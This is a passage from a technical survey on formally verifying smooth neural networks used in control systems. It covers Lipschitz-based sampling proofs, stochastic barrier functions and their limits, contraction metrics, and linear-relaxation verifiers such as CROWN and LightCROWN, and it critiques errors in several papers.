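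Entesari and colleagues give this as the range for the true figure, but their own results narrow it to between 47.16% and 48.46%. A standard gradient-based attack left 48.46% of the images correctly classified. Each successful attack proves that an image can be misclassified, so the true figure cannot be higher. The curvature formula, however, can predict a successful attack without running one.

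### A quadrotor controlled by a neural network

The most direct comparison of the three bounds uses a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Its controller is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs. The network was trained to imitate a conventional controller that steers the quadrotor to the origin while avoiding two spherical obstacles. The task is to enclose every state the quadrotor can reach from a box of starting states in each of ten 0.1-second steps. If the enclosures never touch an obstacle, the flight is safe.

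At each step, the verifier computes how far the next state can extend in several directions. For each direction, it must find the maximum of a function over a box. It does this by branch and bound, repeatedly bounding the function and splitting the box until the upper and lower bounds on the maximum differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

Sharifi and Fazlyab compared $U_0$ with a method that uses the smaller of $U_0$ and $U_1$, and two years later Entesari and Fazlyab compared a first-order method with HITAB:

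| Comparison | Tolerance | Bound | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifi and Fazlyab | 0.01 | $U_0$ | 4.89 million | 679 s |
| | 0.01 | $U_0$ and $U_1$ | 930,000 | 386 s |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 0.01 | first-order | 908,000 | 320 s |
| | 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| | 0.001 | first-order | 1.61 million | 555 s |
| | 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s |

Using the gradient reduced the number of branches by a factor of five, and using the Hessian reduced it by almost another factor of eight at the looser tolerance. In a separate test with a memory limit, Sharifi and Fazlyab proved that the quadrotor avoids both obstacles, while the method that used $U_0$ alone ran out of memory.

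The quality of the Lipschitz constants matters about as much as the choice of bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab ran their first-order method at a tolerance of 0.01 with three sets of constants. It needed 1.67 million branches and 711 seconds with norm products, 930,000 branches and 375 seconds with loop transformation, and 460,000 branches and 181 seconds with LipSDP. LipSDP took about 7 seconds to compute the constants but saved more than three minutes of splitting compared with loop transformation. On a much smaller problem with two state variables, the whole proof took about half a second with loop transformation, and LipSDP was slower because of its extra computation.

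HITAB's speed advantage almost disappears at the tighter tolerance. It still needs fewer than a third as many branches as the first-order method, but it forms the Hessian and computes its largest eigenvalue on each one. From the reported totals, a branch takes about 0.35 milliseconds with the first-order method and between 0.9 and 1.2 milliseconds with HITAB. The remaining difference of 24 seconds is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 40 seconds. Entesari and Fazlyab ran everything on CPUs and expect GPUs to speed up the method considerably.

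The smaller reduction in branches at the tighter tolerance is more surprising, since $U_2$ should work best on small boxes. One possible reason is that $U_2$ maximises the linear and quadratic terms separately. As a box shrinks, the cubic term becomes negligible, but the error from maximising them separately shrinks only with the square of the box's width, as the error of $U_1$ does. Using the Hessian would then reduce the error by a roughly constant factor, however small the box.

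The box version of $U_2$ can also be much too large for long, thin boxes. After scaling by the box's half-widths, it multiplies the largest eigenvalue by the number of inputs, as if all the sides were equally long. In a six-dimensional box with one side ten times longer than the others, this can make the quadratic term almost six times larger than the one in $U_1$. HITAB can use $U_1$ instead, but the work of computing the Hessian is then wasted.

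## How is a condition that itself contains derivatives checked from samples?

The quadrotor proof used the Hessian's Lipschitz constant only to save time. A barrier condition for a noisy system contains the Hessian, so proving it from samples requires a bound on how fast the Hessian changes. Conditions on contraction metrics contain first derivatives, so they require a similar bound on how fast those derivatives change.

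### The Lipschitz constant of a barrier condition

Let $B$ be a network that is nonnegative on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones. With the controller fixed, let $F(x)$ be the drift, $\sigma$ a constant noise matrix and $\kappa$ a positive constant. We want to prove that, at every state in the region,

$$q(x) = \nabla B \cdot F + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sigma^\top \nabla^2 B\,\sigma\big) + \kappa B \ge 0.$$

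By the covering argument, it is enough that $q(x_i) \ge L_q r$ at every checked point $x_i$, where $r$ is the covering radius and $L_q$ is a Lipschitz constant of $q$. We can find $L_q$ by bounding the Lipschitz constant of each term of $q$. The first term is a product, so we bound the changes in its two factors separately, as we did for the Jacobian of a deep network. This gives the Lipschitz constant $\sup\|F\|\,L_{\nabla B} + \sup\|\nabla B\|\,L_F$ for that term.

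The trace term is half the sum of $\sigma_j^\top \nabla^2 B\,\sigma_j$ over the columns $\sigma_j$ of $\sigma$. If the Hessian changes by a matrix of spectral norm $d$, each of these numbers changes by at most $d\,\|\sigma_j\|^2$. Adding everything up gives

$$L_q = \sup\|F\|\,L_{\nabla B} + \sup\|\nabla B\|\,L_F + \tfrac12\|\sigma\|_F^2\,L_{\nabla^2 B} + \kappa L_B,$$

where $\|\sigma\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\sigma$. If the noise strength varies with the state, there is one more term, the largest curvature times the rate of change of $\sigma\sigma^\top$.

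Consider $B(x) = \tanh(wx)$ and $F(x) = -x$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$. The Lipschitz constants of $B$, its slope and its second derivative are $w$, $0.770w^2$ and $2w^3$. (This $B$ isn't a valid barrier, since $q$ is negative just to the right of zero, but it shows how the constant grows.)

| $w$ | $\sup\lvert F\rvert\,L_{\nabla B}$ | $\sup\lvert\nabla B\rvert\,L_F$ | $\tfrac12\sigma^2 L_{\nabla^2 B}$ | $\kappa L_B$ | Total $L_q$ | True constant |
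|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 36.3 | 16 |
| 8 | 49.3 | 8 | 128 | 8 | 193.3 | 128 |

Doubling the input weight multiplies the Hessian term by eight, so this term soon dominates. It is also the term that a tighter bound can't remove. In this example, the derivative of $\nabla B \cdot F$ contains $-B'$, which cancels the $+B'$ from $\kappa B$, but the true constant still equals the Hessian term. With a margin of 0.1, the bound requires 91 points for $w = 2$ and 364 for $w = 4$. In six dimensions, the same fourfold increase in $L_q$ would multiply the number of points by about 4,000.

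Two continuous derivatives make $q$ well defined, but they don't limit how quickly the Hessian can change. For example, suppose we check the condition at points 0.001 apart, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a curvature of at most 5. Between two points, $B''$ could drop from 0 to $-5$ and return. This would lower $q$ by about 0.6, but the slope would change by less than 0.005 and $B$ by less than 0.00001, too little to reveal the drop. A Lipschitz constant for the Hessian rules this out.

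The third derivative doesn't have to exist everywhere. The activation $\max(0,z)^3$ has second derivative $6\max(0,z)$, which is Lipschitz although its slope jumps at zero.

### Building the margin into training

Tayal and colleagues train a barrier $h$ so that it needs no separate verification afterwards. They start from a set of states that must be safe and a set that must be unsafe, and define three functions that should be at most zero:

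- $q_1 = -h$ on the safe set.
- $q_2 = h + \delta$ on the unsafe set, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.
- $q_3 = -\big(\nabla h \cdot F + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\sigma^\top\nabla^2 h\,\sigma) + \kappa(h)\big)$ on the whole region.

A number $\psi$ serves as an upper limit on all three functions at the samples. If $\bar\epsilon$ is the covering radius and $L_{\max}$ is the largest of the three Lipschitz constants, the barrier condition holds everywhere when

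$$L_{\max}\,\bar\epsilon + \psi \le 0.$$

This is the covering argument with $-\psi$ as the margin. (The samples from the safe and unsafe sets must cover those sets separately, because $q_1$ and $q_2$ are set to zero outside them and so can jump at their edges.)

The main training loss is a sum, with adjustable weights, of the averages of $\max(0, q_k(x_i) - \psi)$ for the three functions. A second loss, $\max(0, L_{\max}\bar\epsilon + \psi)$, pushes $\psi$ down until the validity condition holds. The two losses are both zero only when every sample has the required margin.

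We choose the limits on the Lipschitz constants before training, so $L_{\max}$ and the target stay fixed as the network changes. However, there may be no network within those limits that satisfies the conditions. If training reaches the maximum number of rounds without meeting its targets, we can't conclude anything from the run.

We also have to choose the input $u$. At each sample, we solve a small optimisation problem to find the permitted input closest to a reference controller's input, subject to the barrier condition. We can reuse that input at nearby states, so it is enough to bound how much $q_3$ changes with the input held constant, without knowing how the optimal input varies between samples.

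### Three networks with the same hidden layer

Training also has to keep the Lipschitz constants of $h$, its gradient and the trace term below their chosen limits. Tayal and colleagues do this for networks with one hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. Differentiating this network gives another network with the same hidden inputs but different activations and output weights:

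| Function | Activation | Output weight of neuron $j$ | Slope limits for tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | $\phi$ | $v_j$ | 0 and 1 |
| $\nabla h$ | $\phi'$ | $v_j w_j$ | −0.770 and 0.770 |
| $\mathrm{tr}(\sigma^\top\nabla^2 h\,\sigma)$ | $\phi''$ | $v_j\,\lVert\sigma^\top w_j\rVert^2$ | −2 and 0.667 |

The diagonal version of LipSDP can bound the Lipschitz constant of each network, given its slope limits. This produces three matrices, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, and the limits hold if none of them has a negative eigenvalue. The method assumes a single hidden layer because the gradient of a deeper network multiplies the slopes of several layers together and no longer has this simple form.

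A third loss, a weighted sum of the terms $-\log\det M_k$, enforces the matrix conditions. It grows without limit as a matrix with positive eigenvalues approaches one with a zero eigenvalue, so the matrices stay valid if they start valid and the training steps are small enough.

A loss of at most zero does not guarantee that the matrix conditions hold, although Tayal and colleagues state that it does. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries $-2$ and $-2$ has determinant 4, so its loss is negative even though both eigenvalues are negative. We should therefore check the eigenvalues of the final matrices directly, which takes very little computation.

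Some of the paper's formulas also need correcting before we can rely on the proof:

- The lemma that introduces the barrier condition requires $h$ to be only continuously differentiable, although the condition contains its Hessian. The networks themselves are unaffected, because the paper uses smooth activations.
- The printed output weights for the trace term contain each input weight once instead of squared, apparently because a symbol is missing its hat. Taken literally, they would understate the constant for large weights.
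- The formula for $L_{\max}$ adds the constants for $h$ and the trace term to a single product for $\nabla h \cdot F$, when the product rule gives two. For $h(x) = x$, $F(x) = 5x$ and $\kappa(h) = h$, it gives 1, but the slope of $q_3$ is $-6$. A tanh network can come as close to this $h$ as we like.

All three are easy to repair, and the formula for $L_q$ above can replace the one for $L_{\max}$.

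Tayal and colleagues test the method on an inverted pendulum and on a mobile robot that must avoid obstacles, with $\kappa(h) = h$ in both cases. They report that the barriers separate safe states from unsafe ones and cover a larger safe region than those from an earlier method.

Like any grid proof, the method is limited to systems with few state variables. With $L_{\max} = 9.1$ and $\psi = -0.1$, a grid on the box $[-1,1]^6$ needs about $10^{14}$ points when distance is measured in the Euclidean norm.

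### A verifier in the training loop

In their 2025 paper on stochastic barriers, Zhang and colleagues keep this method as an option but also offer one that doesn't require dense samples or limit the network to one hidden layer. The alternative, which they also use for ReLU barriers, runs a verifier in the training loop. It adds any violating state the verifier finds to the training data and continues training until the verifier proves that there are none.

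For a smooth network, the search is a nonlinear program that an exact solver such as dReal can handle. If the input has no limits, the condition can again fail only where the input has no effect on $h$, so the solver looks for a state where

$$\nabla h \cdot G = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla h \cdot f + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sigma^\top\nabla^2 h\,\sigma\big) + \kappa(h) < 0.$$

A complete check must also confirm that every state with $h \ge 0$ is really safe.

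The samples now only guide the training, so the gaps between them don't affect the proof, which needs no Lipschitz constants. But the solver has to handle the whole network and its first two derivatives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that solvers of this kind typically handle only low-dimensional systems or small networks. The loop therefore makes deeper networks possible in principle, but high-dimensional systems remain difficult.

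### Does the inequality keep the system safe?

Even a proof that $q \ge 0$ everywhere does not prove that the system stays safe. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed otherwise in its Theorem 3, which says that if $\mathcal{L}h \ge -h$ wherever $h$ is positive, a system that starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability one. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the infinitesimal generator, so the theorem's condition is $q \ge 0$ with $\kappa = 1$.

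*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows with a simple example that the theorem is false. Let the state be a Brownian motion and let $h(x) = x$. The motion has no drift and $h$ has no curvature, so the condition becomes $0 \ge -x$, which holds for every positive $x$. But a Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 92% probability of becoming negative within 100 units of time, and it is certain to do so eventually.

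The original proof follows the path from one crossing of a chosen level to the next and bounds $h$ on each interval in turn. It assumes that these intervals together cover all of time. But as soon as a Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often, so all the crossing times in the proof coincide and the proof doesn't cover any time after the first crossing. So and colleagues list five later papers that used the incorrect guarantee.

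Tayal and colleagues require their condition at unsafe states as well, which excludes this particular example, since $0 \ge -x$ is false for negative $x$. A small change gets around that. Take

$$dx = -x\,dt + dW, \qquad h(x) = x, \qquad \kappa = 1.$$

Now $q = -x + x = 0$, so the condition holds at every state, but in the long run the state is negative half the time. A positive margin doesn't fix this. If the drift is $0.1 - x$, then $q = 0.1$ everywhere, but the state is still negative about 44% of the time. The verified inequality therefore doesn't imply the paper's final theorem, which says that the trained controller keeps the system in the safe set.

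### What the inequality does prove

The inequality does give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a limited time. Suppose that $h$ never exceeds $M$ and that the safe set lies inside the checked region. Let $\tau$ be the time when $h$ first reaches zero or a deadline $T$, whichever comes first. Because $\mathcal{L}h \ge -\kappa h$, the expected value of $e^{\kappa t}h(x_t)$ can't fall before $\tau$. Dynkin's formula therefore gives

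$$h(x_0) \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa\tau}h(x_\tau)\big] \le e^{\kappa T} M \cdot P(\text{safe until } T),$$

since $h(x_\tau)$ is zero on every path that leaves the safe set. Rearranging,

$$P(\text{safe until } T) \ge \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,e^{-\kappa T}.$$

Without noise, a larger $\kappa$ makes the barrier condition easier to satisfy and the system still never leaves the safe set, but with noise, the guarantee weakens as $\kappa$ grows. If $h(x_0)/M = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 1$, the lower bound on the probability of staying in the safe set is 33% for one unit of time and 0.6% for five. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it is 89% and 86%.

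We can't always make $\kappa$ that small. At the maximum of $h$, the gradient is zero, so no controller can affect $q$ there. The Hessian has no positive eigenvalue there either, so the trace term is zero or negative, and $\kappa M$ has to offset it. For $h(x) = 1 - x^2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the trace term is $-0.25$, so $\kappa$ must be at least 0.25. Even from the best starting state, the bound is then at most 78% for one unit of time and 29% for five.

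*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) also proposes a barrier function for evaluating the probability that a path stays in the safe set. For a neural barrier, this is a more realistic aim than certainty.

### What certainty would require

A reciprocal barrier, by contrast, does guarantee safety with probability one. It tends to infinity at the edge of the safe set, as $1/h$ does, and its expected rate of increase must not exceed a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge. So and colleagues found the same gap in the original proof for these barriers, but proved the result another way, using Tanaka's formula.

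They then rewrite the condition for $1/h$ in terms of $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}h - \frac{\|\sigma^\top\nabla h\|^2}{h} \ge -h^2\,\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Compared with the original condition, the important new part is the fraction, which compares the noise that pushes the state towards or away from the edge with the distance to the edge. Unless this noise disappears at the edge, the fraction grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero, and $\mathcal{L}h$ must grow with it. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also points out that the inputs have to be unbounded at the edge of the safe set.

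Even a drift that becomes infinite as $h$ approaches zero may not keep $h$ positive if the drift grows too slowly. Suppose the drift of $h$ is $h^{-p}$ and the noise acting on $h$ has strength 1. In this case, So and colleagues show that $h$ reaches zero with positive probability if $p < 1$ and never reaches it if $p \ge 1$. A drift of $1/\sqrt h$ is therefore insufficient.

A smooth network has bounded derivatives on a bounded region, and actuators have limited force, so they can give $h$ only a bounded drift. For example, if $h$ starts at 0.1 with a constant drift of 10 and noise of strength 1, it still reaches zero with probability $e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$. Safety can be certain only if the noise can't push the state across the edge of the safe set. When noise persists at that edge, a verified neural barrier can guarantee safety only with some probability, regardless of how much sampling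 or training is done.

### Contraction metrics

A contraction metric shows that neighbouring trajectories converge, and its condition contains derivatives of both the network and the dynamics. We measure the distance between two very close states with a matrix $M(x)$ that may vary from place to place. If the states differ by a tiny vector $\delta$, the squared distance is $\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta$. The vector $\delta$ changes at the rate $A\delta$, where $A(x)$ is the Jacobian of the dynamics $\dot x = f(x)$. The squared distance therefore changes at the rate

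$$\delta^\top\big(\dot M + A^\top M + MA\big)\delta,$$

where $\dot M$ is the derivative of $M$ along the motion. The distance shrinks at rate $\lambda$ or faster if

$$C(x) = \dot M + A^\top M + MA + 2\lambda M$$

has no positive eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of $M$ lie between $a$ and $b$, ordinary distances between neighbouring states are at most $\sqrt{b/a}\,e^{-\lambda t}$ times their starting values.

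A sampled check needs a Lipschitz constant for the largest eigenvalue of $C$, which never changes faster than $C$ itself. The product rule gives

$$L_C \le \sup\|f\|\,L_{\nabla M} + 3L_f L_M + 2b\,L_A + 2\lambda L_M.$$

The condition contains only first derivatives, so its Lipschitz constant requires bounds on the second derivatives of both the metric and the dynamics.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, carries out such a proof with a very small network. Six tanh neurons produce the three entries of a triangular $2\times2$ matrix $L(x)$, and the metric is $M = 0.1I + L^\top L$. This form guarantees that $M$ is positive definite whatever the weights are. The test system is

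$$\dot x_1 = -x_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + x_1^2$$

on the box $[-2,2]^2$, with a required rate of 0.4. The verifier checks the largest eigenvalue of $C$ divided by the trace of $M$, so multiplying the whole metric by a constant doesn't affect the result. It rounds every calculation in the safe direction, which means that the proof covers the actual stored weights and not just an idealised network.

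The grid has 8,001 points per axis, or 64 million in total. Preciado trained the network from 20 random starting points and proved 13 of the resulting metrics. For one of them, the worst value on the grid was $-0.0281$. The Lipschitz constant was about 54 and the covering radius 0.00035, so the value could be up to 0.0191 higher between grid points. That leaves a proven margin of just over 0.009 everywhere, about a third of the smallest margin on the grid.

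This metric was one of the easier ones to check. The median Lipschitz bound among the 13 metrics was 413, and only one would have passed on a grid with 2,001 points per axis. Metrics built from linear functions of the state, without a neural network, had a median bound of 8.6 and passed on that coarser grid in 19 of 20 runs. The two sets of experiments also used different training settings and bounding methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the network.

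Checking the full two-dimensional grid took only about 11 seconds. For the simpler metrics, Preciado estimates that the same ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant would require $2.4\times10^{11}$ points in four dimensions and $4.1\times10^{17}$ in six.

### When the margin and the Lipschitz constant rise together

In Preciado's experiments with the simpler metrics, training with a fixed margin of 0.05 on a coarse grid of 121 points per axis got stuck in 19 of 20 runs. The metrics typically satisfied the training requirement, so the loss was zero and training stopped changing them, but verification required a larger margin.

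Raising the training margin to the verifier's current requirement failed in all 20 runs on the coarse grid. Training increased the margin by making the metric steeper, which raised the Lipschitz bound and therefore the required margin. In the worst run, the bound grew by a factor of almost ten million.

A finer grid solved the problem for these metrics. With 2,001 points per axis, even the fixed margin worked in all 20 runs, and tying the margin to the verifier's requirement gave no improvement. Fixing the Lipschitz limits in advance, as Tayal and colleagues do, also prevents this runaway growth, but training may then fail to find a valid certificate.

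### What the contraction proof is worth

The test system doesn't need a neural metric. Preciado points out that the constant matrix $M = \mathrm{diag}(12, 1)$ works on the whole box. It gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -14.4 & 2x_1 \\ 2x_1 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant, $17.28 - 4x_1^2$, is positive for $|x_1| \le 2$. Both eigenvalues are therefore negative, and a few lines of algebra prove what the network needed 64 million checks to show. The experiment demonstrates that the method works, but not that it achieves anything simpler methods can't.

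The guarantee also applies only while the system stays in the box. The state can leave the box at the corner $(2,2)$, for example, where $\dot x_2 = 2$ carries it out through the top. To conclude that two distant trajectories converge, we also need a path of states connecting them that stays inside as it moves. Preciado therefore states the result only for tiny displacements, unless a separate argument shows that the states stay inside.

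He supplies such an argument for a second system, a model of two connected electrical generators, where an energy function shows that the state can't leave a certain region. A network of the same size, checked by splitting the box instead of using a uniform grid, gave a valid metric in all 20 runs on a box of half-width 0.25. It gave none on boxes of half-width 0.5 and 0.75, though allowing eight times as many subdivisions proved two of the trained metrics valid on the 0.5 box. A constant matrix again works on the smallest box, but the same matrix fails on the larger two, so a neural metric might have been useful there.

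A condition that contains the Jacobian of the dynamics also requires an accurate model of that Jacobian. Suppose the true system is $f + d$, where the error $d$ has size at most $\delta_0$ and its Jacobian has norm at most $\delta_1$. Preciado proves that a metric verified for $f$ also works for the true system if

$$\eta > \mu_1\delta_0 + 2b\,\delta_1,$$

where $\eta$ is the proven margin of $C$ and $\mu_1$ bounds the derivative of the metric. For the neural metric above, $\eta$ is 0.0018 and $b$ is 5.24, so a Jacobian error of 0.00018 would exceed the whole margin, even if the model predicted every velocity almost perfectly.

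In another experiment, he fitted a model to 300 measurements from 12 trajectories of the test system and verified a polynomial metric for it with a margin of 0.005. The model's errors used up 95% of that margin, mostly through the Jacobian term. He could bound these errors only because he knew the true equations. Measurements alone don't bound the Jacobian error at states between the measured ones, for the same reason that checking a network's values alone doesn't bound its slope.

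## Can smooth networks be verified without Lipschitz constants?

Enclosure methods can verify smooth networks without Lipschitz constants. They check whole boxes of inputs rather than single points, so there are no gaps between points to account for. For each box, the verifier computes a range that is certain to contain every value of $g$ there. If the top of the range is at or below zero, the property holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again. For a condition that contains the Hessian, these methods need a range for the Hessian on each box but no limit on how fast it changes.

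### Interval arithmetic

The simplest enclosure replaces every number with an interval, as we did earlier to bound a Jacobian. To add two intervals, we add their lower ends together and their upper ends together. Tanh never decreases, so it maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\tanh l, \tanh u]$.

Take the network $f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 0.5. The first neuron's input lies between 1 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0.762 and 0.905. The second neuron's input lies between $-1$ and $-0.5$, so its output lies between $-0.762$ and $-0.462$. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a range of 1.224 to 1.667 for $f$.

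The true range is 1.367 to 1.523, so the interval is almost three times too wide. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so the lower end combines the first neuron's output at $x = 0$ with the second's at $x = 0.5$, although both neurons always receive the same $x$.

### A line above and a line below

Linear relaxation encloses each activation between two straight lines, so the bounds still depend on the activation's input. Between 1 and 1.5, tanh bends downwards, so the chord joining its endpoints is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. Between $-1$ and $-0.5$ it bends upwards, so the chord is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound.

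To get an upper bound on $f$, we take the upper line for the first neuron and subtract the lower line for the second. With tangents at the midpoints, this gives

$$f(x) \le 1.483 - 0.316\,(x - 0.25),$$

which is at most 1.562 on the interval. The two chords give the lower bound $f(x) \ge 1.523 - 0.312x$, which is at least 1.367. The new range is less than half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, because the $x$ terms of the two neurons partly cancel.

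CROWN, a 2018 method for networks with general activation functions, extends this to many layers by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Each neuron's input is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons. Substitute these sums and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

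The result is a linear function of the inputs, and its maximum over a box is easy to find. The lines for a neuron depend on the range of its input, so the verifier has to bound the earlier layers first.

### Choosing the lines

Tanh bends upwards below its inflection point, zero, and downwards above it, so the lines need more care if a neuron's input can fall on either side. Between $-1$ and 2, for example, the chord crosses the curve, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A tangent at any point from about 0.46 to 2 is a valid upper line, but a tangent between zero and about 0.46 passes below the curve at $-1$. If the input lies between $-1$ and 0.1, no tangent at a point in that range works, and the chord is the best upper line.

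When several tangents are valid, the choice affects the bound. In the two-neuron example, suppose we place both tangents at $x = 0$ instead of at the midpoints. Both have slope 0.42, so the $x$ terms cancel and the upper bound becomes 1.523, which is exact.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, automate this choice for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope at $z$ is $1/(2 + 2\cosh z)$, so a tangent with slope $\alpha$ touches the curve at

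$$z = \pm\cosh^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\alpha} - 1\Big),$$

with the plus sign for upper lines and the minus sign for lower ones. The slope therefore determines the whole line, and each neuron has just one number to adjust. The method improves the final bound by gradient ascent on these slopes and keeps each slope within its permitted range. Any permitted slopes give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. A neuron's weight in the sum can change sign during the search, so the method works out at every step whether each neuron needs an upper or a lower line.

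The relaxation is the tightest possible for each neuron separately, but it doesn't capture all the relationships between neurons. (The printed test for when to use the chord also contains a slip. It compares the ends of the input range where it should compare the sigmoid's values there, and taken literally it would never select the chord.)

### Splitting boxes or splitting neurons

If the bounds are too loose to decide a property, the verifier can split the box of inputs. This works well for control systems with a few state variables, but poorly for images, which have thousands of inputs. The verifier can instead split the range of a neuron's input, for example at zero. Tanh bends only one way on each side of zero, so the lines that bound it fit more closely.

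Chevalier and colleagues describe a framework called GenBaB that does this for many nonlinear functions, including sigmoid, tanh, sine and products of two variables. It splits at points it has optimised in advance. One split at zero makes a ReLU neuron exactly linear, whereas each split of a tanh neuron only brings the bounding lines closer to the curve.

The competition-winning verifier α,β-CROWN can bound any function given as a graph of elementary operations, not just a network's output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it to verify Lyapunov and barrier conditions, with branch and bound over the states.

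### Enclosing the gradient

A barrier condition contains the product of the network's gradient and the system's velocity. Even if we have lines around each factor, their product is no longer linear. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, deal with this by using McCormick relaxation, a technique from the 1970s. Suppose $p$ is at least $\underline p$ and $q$ is at least $\underline q$. Then $(p - \underline p)(q - \underline q) \ge 0$, and multiplying out gives

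$$pq \ge \underline p\,q + \underline q\,p - \underline p\,\underline q.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $p$ and $q$. The upper limits on $p$ and $q$ give a second lower bound, and combining an upper limit on one factor with a lower limit on the other gives two upper bounds.

For example, suppose the gradient is $x$ and the velocity is $1 - x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 on their product. McCormick's two upper bounds are $x$ and $1 - x$, and their average is $\tfrac12$ everywhere. The product's true maximum is $\tfrac14$.

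Vertovec and colleagues use this relaxation twice. First, they enclose the slope of each activation between two lines and multiply the layers' Jacobians, starting from the output, to get linear bounds on the gradient. Then they multiply these bounds by linear bounds on the dynamics, which come from a Taylor expansion with a bound on its error. If the controller can choose its input, they also include the effect of the best permitted choice.

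The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. A linear function on a simplex has its minimum at a vertex, so with $n$ state variables, checking a linear bound on a region takes only $n+1$ evaluations. When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the simplex in two across its longest edge. If the opposite bounds show that the condition fails somewhere, the certificate is invalid.

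The tests use tanh networks and compare the method with dReal on the same networks. The new method proved the condition on the whole state space in all six cases:

| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
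| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Where both methods finished, the one using linear bounds was more than 300 times faster. Some of that gap may come from hardware, since it runs in batches on a graphics card. The network in the last row needed over 2,000 times as many regions as the one in the first, although both had the same number of hidden neurons, so the amount of computation depends only partly on network size.

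### LightCROWN

*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach called LightCROWN. For each neuron, LightCROWN computes the exact range of the activation's slope over its input range. The slope of tanh is largest at zero and falls on both sides, so its minimum is at whichever end of the input range is further from zero. Its maximum is 1 if the range contains zero and otherwise occurs at the nearer end. For other smooth activations, the largest and smallest slopes can also occur where the second derivative is zero, so LightCROWN checks those points too. It then multiplies the slope intervals through the layers, as in the earlier interval calculation for the Jacobian.

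The experiments use networks with one hidden layer on three systems. A uniform grid first divides the state space into boxes, and the verifier checks only those that appear to meet the edge of the safe set. The table shows the share of these boxes that each method certified and the time it took. BBV is an earlier branch-and-bound verifier. All the networks in the table had adversarial training, which exposes them to the worst small changes to each training state.

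| System | State dimensions | Hidden neurons | CROWN | BBV | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 99.2% (28 s) | 99.2% (48 s) | 99.3% (27 s) |
| Dubins car | 3 | 64 | 75.6% (96 s) | 75.7% (84 s) | 90.5% (80 s) |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 | 37.5% (1,503 s) | 42.1% (1,502 s) | 92.8% (903 s) |

These figures are for the mildest form of the barrier condition. With the strictest form tested, LightCROWN's rate for the quadrotor fell to 44.7%, compared with 13.6% for CROWN. With ordinary training and the mildest form, the quadrotor rates were 71.2% for LightCROWN and 48.8% for each of the other two.

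None of these results proves that a barrier is valid, because a proof requires every box to pass. The abstract mentions success rates of "up to 100%", but the highest rate in the paper's tables is 99.3%. The algorithm labels a failed box "unsafe", although the bounds may be too loose there.

The paper also says that LightCROWN's gradient bounds are provably at least as tight as CROWN's. This is true of the slope range for a single neuron. But with ordinary training and a slightly stricter condition, LightCROWN certified 47.9% of the boxes for the Dubins car, while CROWN certified 50.5%. LightCROWN couldn't have certified fewer boxes if its bounds were never looser and the rest of the check were the same. One possible reason is that LightCROWN's intervals discard the dependence on the state, which CROWN's linear bounds preserve.

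A more serious problem is that the method keeps a box only if the barrier is positive at some corners and negative at others. The edge of the safe set could pass through the middle of a box where the barrier has the same sign at every corner, and the verifier would never check that box. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the barrier is nearly monotonic in each small box, but they don't verify that assumption. The method wouldn't need it if it computed a range for the barrier on each box and discarded only the boxes whose range excludes zero.

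### Enclosing the Hessian

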